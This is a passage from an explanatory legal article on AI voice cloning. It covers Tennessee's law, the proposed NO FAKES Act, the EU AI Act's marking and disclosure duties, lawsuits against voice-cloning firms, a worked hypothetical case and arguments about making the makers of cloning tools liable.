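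The Tennessee law covers both recordings and simulations of a voice, as long as the voice is readily identifiable as a particular person's. It forbids knowingly using someone's voice in advertising without consent, and making it available to the public in other ways while knowing that the person hasn't authorised it.

Toolmakers can be liable too, if the "primary purpose or function" of their tool is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. This clause would clearly cover a website that sells imitations of famous singers. ElevenLabs would argue that its customers mostly make speech they have a right to make. Someone whose voice was cloned might reply that the relevant product is Instant Voice Cloning, whose only function is to reproduce a person's voice, and that ElevenLabs doesn't know how often the person has agreed. No published decision seems to have settled how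 the clause applies to a general cloning service.

New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. In California, a federal appeals court held in 1988 that Bette Midler could sue over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her, so advertisers could be liable for imitating a voice long before AI voice cloning existed. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* notes that people whose voices are copied can still use these varied state laws while Congress considers a national one.

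### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in every person's voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that the bill's supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms.

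On 30 September, two days after the launch of v4, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz was worried about free speech, including satire from sites like The Onion. Chris Coons, Blackburn's Democratic co-sponsor, replied that the bill had been through hearings and committee revisions and was ready to pass. It doesn't appear to have become law.

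The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would make it unlawful to distribute a "digital replica" of someone's voice to the public without authorisation. It has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, so Cruz's objection is partly about whether a satirist could rely on the exception without an expensive lawsuit. The committee replaced this text in June, so some details may have changed.

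The bill would resolve some difficult consent cases. A living person could license their voice for at most ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses in reasonable detail. A vague contract from 1998 would probably fail that test. A licence for a child's voice could last at most five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. Contracts under a collective bargaining agreement on digital replicas would be exempt from these limits. After a person's death, their heirs would control the voice for ten years, and could renew it in five-year steps for up to 70 years if they kept using the voice publicly.

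Toolmakers would be liable in any of three situations:

- They designed the product primarily to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- The product has only limited commercial use apart from making such replicas.
- They promote it for making such replicas, or knowingly work with someone who does.

A toolmaker would also have to know that its product fits one of these descriptions, or deliberately avoid finding out. If the product fits none of them, the toolmaker wouldn't be liable for the replicas its customers make. ElevenLabs' service can clone almost anyone and has many lawful uses, from audiobooks to telephone agents, so the company would very probably not be liable as a toolmaker. The provisions on toolmakers don't require them to check that the speaker consented. This may be partly why technology firms support the bill.

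The NO FAKES Act would do little about false emergency calls, although Senator Marsha Blackburn presents it partly as a response to scammers. Its ban covers replicas made available to the public, which probably doesn't include a call to one relative. The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, according to her office's announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. States might then be unable to impose stricter duties on cloning services.

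### The European duty to mark and disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates speech to mark its audio as artificial in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses the system professionally (the "deployer") must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons.

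These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market by that date, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed in May to extend the deadline for the marking duty alone to 2 December 2026. ElevenLabs released v4 on 28 September, so the marking duty should have applied to it from the first day. ElevenLabs might argue that v4 is only an update to an existing service, but the extension would then have covered only v4's first nine weeks, and it has now ended.

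ElevenLabs' watermark and signed records are the kinds of mark the Act calls for. The Act also requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Interoperability may be the weakest point, because only ElevenLabs' own detector can currently read its watermark. A company that sells speech from v4 as part of its own AI system may also count as a provider, and would then need to ensure that the watermark survives in its product.

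The duty to disclose a cloned voice is separate from the need for consent. Even if an author lets her publisher narrate a book with her clone, the publisher probably has to tell listeners, who would otherwise think she was reading it herself. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. A business that uses v4 Turbo to answer the phone also has to design the system so that callers learn they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

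Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The Act applies to American providers that offer their systems in the EU. It won't stop fraudsters, who don't intend to disclose anything, but it could make honest uses easier to recognise.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

In August 2024, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett joined an author and publishers in suing ElevenLabs in a federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had used the narrators' recordings to make two of its ready-made voices, Bella and Adam. The case settled without a ruling on whether ElevenLabs had broken the law. It also concerned voices that ElevenLabs itself offered, whereas the usual complaint about instant cloning is that a customer copied someone's voice.

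Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued ElevenLabs' rival Lovo, saying it had obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them continue with claims under New York's laws on the commercial use of a person's voice and on deceptive business practices. The state laws gave the actors a better chance because copyright protects a particular recording, not the sound of someone's voice.

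Senator Hassan sent ElevenLabs questions in a letter in April 2026, but the company doesn't seem to have answered publicly. A senator's letter doesn't by itself compel a reply. Consumer Reports has called for stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection laws, which wouldn't require new legislation from Congress.

### A colleague's voice in an advertisement

Suppose Anna and Ben work in a furniture shop. Anna leaves Ben a ten-second voice message about a delivery. Ben clones her voice with v4 without asking her and uses it in an online advertisement for the shop, in which she seems to recommend a sofa.

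In Tennessee, Anna could sue Ben for knowingly using her voice in advertising without her consent. She could also sue the shop if the manager knew she hadn't agreed. Even if he didn't know, she might be able to sue the shop because Ben was doing his job. If the shop keeps running the advertisement after she complains, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. She could ask the court to stop the advertisement, compensate her for her losses, and award her any profits that came from using her voice.

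Anna would have to show that the voice is readily identifiable as hers, and a clone made from ten seconds of speech may not be. She has good evidence if her friends recognise her immediately, but if nobody does, her claim is weak even if Ben clearly intended to copy her. Her losses may also be small, because a shop assistant can't easily show that advertisers would have paid much for her voice.

A claim against ElevenLabs would be harder. Anna could rely on the Tennessee clause about tools, or argue that the company was negligent in accepting Ben's word. ElevenLabs would point to the tool's many lawful uses and to Ben's false declaration. It might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content provided by others. It is unclear whether that protection covers speech generated by the company's own model.

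If the shop were in Germany instead, Anna could sue Ben and the shop for violating her general right of personality, which protects her voice. A Berlin court applied this right to an AI imitation in August 2025. The voice actor Manfred Lehmann, known in Germany for dubbing Bruce Willis, sued a man who had used a synthetic voice resembling his in two YouTube videos. The court awarded him €4,000, based on what a licence would have cost. Anna would presumably get less because her voice isn't famous, but she could still have the advertisement stopped.

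She would also have a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Her message is personal data, and the shop would struggle to justify using it in an advertisement without her consent. She could seek compensation or complain to a data protection authority. ElevenLabs also processes the recording. If it uses the recording to improve its own models, it is probably responsible for that use itself, so Anna could ask it directly to delete the data.

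The AI Act adds the duties to mark and disclose. If the shop presents the voice as Anna's real voice, it could be fined even though the audio carries ElevenLabs' watermark. A clear "AI-generated voice" label would satisfy the disclosure duty, but the shop would still lack Anna's consent. Any fine would go to the state, so Anna would have to seek compensation under German law and the GDPR.

### Should toolmakers be liable?

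The best argument for holding toolmakers liable is that they can prevent harm more easily than anyone else. Anna can't stop strangers from uploading her voice, and she may never find out who did. ElevenLabs handles every clone on its ordinary service and could ask for the speaker's agreement before making it. It also earns money from the service, while Ben may be unable to pay damages.

American courts sometimes assess carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Applied to a consent check, the test would be

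B < e × p × L,

where B is the cost of the check for each clone, including the trouble it causes honest users, e is the share of misuse that the check prevents, p is the probability that a clone is misused and L is the average harm when that happens. If the inequality holds, leaving out the check looks careless.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check costs $0.10 per clone and prevents half of all misuse, that one clone in 5,000 is misused and that the average harm is $3,000. The expected benefit is

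0.5 × (1 / 5,000) × $3,000 = $0.30,

so the provider should make the check. If only one clone in 50,000 is misused, the benefit falls to $0.03 and the check costs more than it saves. ElevenLabs is in a far better position to estimate these numbers than its critics are, which is a good reason for it to answer questions like Hassan's.

Opponents of toolmaker liability point out that the same service helps patients and teachers as well as fraudsters, and that a provider often can't tell them apart. A company that had to pay for every misuse might refuse unusual voices, satire and users with incomplete paperwork. Some users would move to open-weight models, where no provider checks what they do. Strict rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, an investment analysis, expects verified identity and consent records to favour platforms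 like ElevenLabs that can absorb the cost of compliance. Sacra also notes that app stores and advertising platforms can restrict a tool they associate with scams long before lawmakers act.

These objections are strong against making toolmakers liable for every misuse, but much weaker against requiring a reasonable consent check. A company could defend itself by showing that it had made the check, even if a determined impostor got through. The NO FAKES Act would require less, because a general-purpose service could accept a ticked box and still be protected. That gives honest developers certainty, but it leaves the speaker to pursue a customer she may be unable to find. Several of ElevenLabs' competitors already ask the speaker to record their consent, so a legal duty to do the same seems quite reasonable.
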